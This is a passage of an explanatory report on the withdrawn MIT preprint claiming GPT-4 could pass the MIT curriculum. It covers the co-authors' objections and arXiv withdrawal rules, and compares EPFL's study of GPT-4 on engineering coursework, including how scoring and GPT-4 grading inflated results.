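The statement came from three of the paper's listed authors: Armando Solar-Lezama, a professor of EECS and associate director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory; Tonio Buonassisi, a professor of mechanical engineering; and Yoon Kim, an assistant professor of EECS. Wccftech quoted them as writing that Drori had posted the paper "without the consent of many of his co-authors", even though he had heard beforehand about faults that needed fixing.

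They also objected that the group had used the course material without permission. Solar-Lezama told the *Chronicle* that nobody had gotten permission from the MIT instructors, although Drori had assured him that someone had, according to iSchools. Some authors had not expected the paper to appear as a preprint.

Only the charge about uncorrected problems concerns the quality of the evidence. If those problems included the ones the students found, some of the authors knew about them before the public did.

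The lack of consent would explain why the professors did not stop the posting, but not how the project got that far. In slides from February 2023, months before the posting, Drori listed a manuscript under review called "Automatically fulfilling the MIT Mathematics and EECS graduation requirements at a human level", with two of the professors, Buonassisi and Solar-Lezama, among the co-authors. The listing does not prove that they had read the manuscript or agreed with its title, but a co-author who saw that title had good reason to ask how the group was grading the answers.

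Chowdhuri and colleagues held the supervising authors responsible without singling out Drori, and their argument also applies to the professors who signed the statement. The professors would presumably reply that Drori posted the paper after hearing that it needed corrections. That is a fair answer about the posting, but a weaker one about the months of work before it.

Drori's side is harder to reconstruct. He concedes part of the charge in his comment on the withdrawal notice, but that comment is about permission to release the data and the fine-tuned model, whereas Solar-Lezama complained about the use of the material itself.

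The paper gives mixed evidence on whether the instructors knew about the project. Zhang and colleagues said they were keeping the dataset private partly to respect "the wishes of instructors who contributed to it", which suggests that they did. But they also described downloading the PDF files for each course, which anyone with access to the course pages could do without asking.

Because permission to publish the questions was hard to get, they had proposed publishing a model fine-tuned on the questions instead. Drori conceded in his comment that publishing the model required permission too. By then the group had already made the 288 test questions and their solutions public in its code repository.

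### What the withdrawal notice leaves out

The withdrawal notice does not mention the unsolvable questions, the leaked answers or the unreliable grading. Someone who read only the notice could reasonably conclude that the result was sound and that the group had simply failed to clear the rights.

The notice is on arXiv, the online archive where Drori had posted the preprint. According to arXiv's help page, *Withdrawing an article*, an article's owner withdraws it by filling in a form and giving a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly. This creates a new version with no text to download, but earlier versions stay available in full. Anyone can therefore still read version 1 of the MIT paper, including its claim of a perfect score.

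arXiv does not accept copyright infringement as a reason for withdrawal and has a separate procedure for it. Drori's reason comes close to that, but it was about the data and the model rather than the text of the paper.

MIT handled a different AI preprint much more bluntly two years later. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported on 1,018 scientists at a large American company, some of whom had received an AI tool for finding new materials. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials. Toner-Rodgers was an economics PhD student at MIT, and the paper attracted a lot of attention before any journal published it.

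On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It had told the author to request a withdrawal, but the author had not done so. MIT therefore asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, although it understood that only authors could submit such requests. Authors normally make these requests, but arXiv can also withdraw a paper that breaks its policies. Its administrators withdrew this one on 20 May.

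MIT doubted the data behind the materials study, whereas nobody accused Drori's group of inventing its questions or GPT-4's answers. The curriculum paper's faults were in the design of its test, and outsiders could check them from the released files. But MIT published its reasons for doubting the materials study, and a reader who looks that study up can find out that the university considers it unreliable. To learn that the curriculum paper is unreliable, a reader has to find the students' critique.

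The 2025 case also shows that if Drori had refused to withdraw the paper, the three professors might not have been able to withdraw it from arXiv themselves, even as co-authors. Only an article's owner, usually the person who posted it, can use the withdrawal form. If none of the three was an owner, they would have had to persuade arXiv to step in.

### Could GPT-4 have earned a degree?

The professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." This goes further than their evidence. The critique showed that the paper had not established its claim, but not how GPT-4 would have done on a sound test.

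The students' own title, "No, GPT4 can't ace MIT", was more careful. To "ace" a course is to get top marks, and a model that answers 58 percent of the questions correctly, the students' provisional figure, falls short of that, though it might still pass.

The professors presumably meant that GPT-4 could not do the work required for a degree, but the paper's dataset could not have shown whether that was true. A degree in mathematics or EECS also requires courses in other sciences and the humanities, and the dataset had none of these. Only 37 of its 4,550 parts came from projects, so a random draw of 288 would contain about two. By the paper's grading, the older GPT-3.5 solved 41 percent of the problem-set parts but only 10 percent of the project parts.

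A much better test came from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from past exams, assignments and exercise sessions in 50 courses. The courses made up between a third and two thirds of the required courses in each of nine programmes. The questions were in English or French. About 62 percent were multiple choice, and the rest needed a written answer.

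The group put each question to GPT-4 with eight different prompts. Several will be familiar from the MIT paper, including zero-shot, chain-of-thought, self-critique and expert prompts. Unlike the MIT cascade, the EPFL program used every prompt on every question, whether or not an earlier answer had been correct. Borges and colleagues could then score the same answers in several ways:

| Method | GPT-4's average score (%) |
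|---|---|
| Question alone (zero-shot) | 55.9 |
| Question with an instruction to reason first | 65.1 |
| Most common result across the eight prompts | 65.8 |
| Best result across the eight prompts | 85.1 |

The 85 percent in the last row, like the MIT paper's 100 percent, depends on the answer key, which is needed to pick the best of eight results. As with the MIT retries, this scoring is also generous for multiple-choice questions, since eight independent random guesses among four options would include the right one about 90 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4's eight answers were not independent guesses and some questions had more than one correct option, but it does mean that 85 percent alone is weak evidence of knowledge.

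Borges and colleagues defend the figure as an estimate of what a student who can recognise a correct answer but not produce one could achieve with GPT-4. That is plausible for some multiple-choice questions but less so for a long derivation, where recognising a correct answer means checking each step. They also report the other scores beside it, so readers can see that about 19 points depend on someone choosing the correct answer.

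The 85 percent figure spread more widely than the others. EPFL's news article about the study, *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), opens with it. In the article, Anna Sotnikova, one of the researchers, attributes the 65 percent figure to "the most basic" prompt. That fits the results if the basic prompt includes an instruction to reason first, since the question alone got 55.9 percent.

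Even the 65.8 needs careful interpretation. For multiple choice, a student could ask eight times and take the most common answer. For written answers, the program instead took the most common grade, which a student without the answer key would never see. Taking the most common grade does not inflate the score as picking the best one does, but the score reflects a typical attempt rather than a method that someone could use.

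### How the EPFL group checked its grader

GPT-4 also graded the written answers at EPFL, using the official solutions and four grades from "Correct" to "Incorrect", worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. The percentages are therefore average marks with partial credit, not the share of answers that were fully correct.

This time, 28 members of the teaching staff checked GPT-4's grading by marking 3,732 answers to 933 questions themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each answer. On average, GPT-4's grades were only 2.75 percentage points higher than theirs.

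GPT-4 and the staff agreed much less on individual grades. GPT-4 gave the same grade to 61 percent of the answers the staff marked "Correct". When the staff marked an answer "Incorrect", GPT-4 usually chose "Mostly Incorrect", which gave a wrong answer a third of the marks. In one course, the average grades differed by 26 points.

A grader could be good enough for EPFL's overall average and still be unsuitable for the MIT paper's method. Grades that are too high and too low can cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, but not in a cascade, because a grade that is too low leads to another attempt and one that is too high ends the search.

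The EPFL results make the paper's 90 percent zero-shot score look even less likely. GPT-4 scored 55.9 percent when given only the question, close to the 58 percent the students found, although the two tests had different questions and marking rules. Borges and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did worst in courses with mathematical derivations. But some of the highest scores in the MIT paper's larger run were in proof-heavy mathematics, including 0.95 in Real Analysis and 0.96 in the Seminar in Algebra. MIT's proofs may have been more familiar to GPT-4, but lenient marking would produce the same pattern.

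### From questions to courses

Borges and colleagues also worked out how many courses GPT-4 would pass at different pass marks, using the most common result for each question. These are four of the nine programmes:

| Programme | Courses passed at 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Physics, bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
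| Computer science, master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |

A student normally has to pass every required course. With a pass mark of 50 percent, GPT-4 would have passed all the sampled courses in three of the nine programmes. With a pass mark of 60 percent, it would not have done so in any. By late 2023, GPT-4 could do enough written work to pass many technical courses, but probably not enough to complete a degree, except where the pass mark was low. These results came a year after the professors' statement and are decent support for its closing line.

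The real course requirements were also stricter than the test. The group left out labs, projects and questions with diagrams, and it excluded about 57 percent of the material it first collected from the dataset. Some EPFL courses deduct marks for wrong answers, but the group did not. On the other hand, a student working with GPT-4 could have asked follow-up questions and corrected its mistakes. The researchers told EPFL in November 2024 that the scores would be higher if they ran the study again.

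### MIT's assessment in 2026

MIT has since reached a very different view of what AI can do with its coursework. In an August report, a committee of faculty, staff and students wrote that AI can give credible solutions or reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, proofs, programming and problems in mathematics and science (MIT, 2026). In *AI and education*, MIT's president, Kornbluth (2026), called the arrival of generative AI a watershed for the university.

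The committee reached this conclusion without testing any models. It met weekly during the spring, held listening sessions and ran a survey that drew 1,632 responses, a response rate of 12 percent. The survey asked people how they used AI and what they thought of it, so it did not measure how many assignments a model would get right. "Credible" is also a lower standard than "correct", and GPT-4's grades had already shown how easily a credible answer can be mistaken for a correct one.

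Still, the committee's view deserves weight because its members included professors of mathematics, physics and computer science, who can judge whether an answer would earn marks in their own courses. The view also fits with newer models' results on harder material, such as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on research calculations in theoretical physics.

Earning an MIT degree still takes more than completing assignments. Supervised, in-person exams are the norm, and students also do lab work and group projects. The committee reports that the most expensive AI tools can complete substantial course projects, or solve very difficult mathematics and coding exercises, overnight. But students have to answer exam questions without these tools, even if the tools could answer them easily.

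The professors' statement about the degree therefore remains literally true of today's models, but the difficulty of the coursework is less and less the reason. Many MIT instructors have responded by giving exams more weight or having students write and code in class. The MIT committee warns that short exams leave little room for the long, difficult work that problem sets are meant to encourage. It recommends oral exams, portfolios built up over a semester, and homework that students must later discuss in class.
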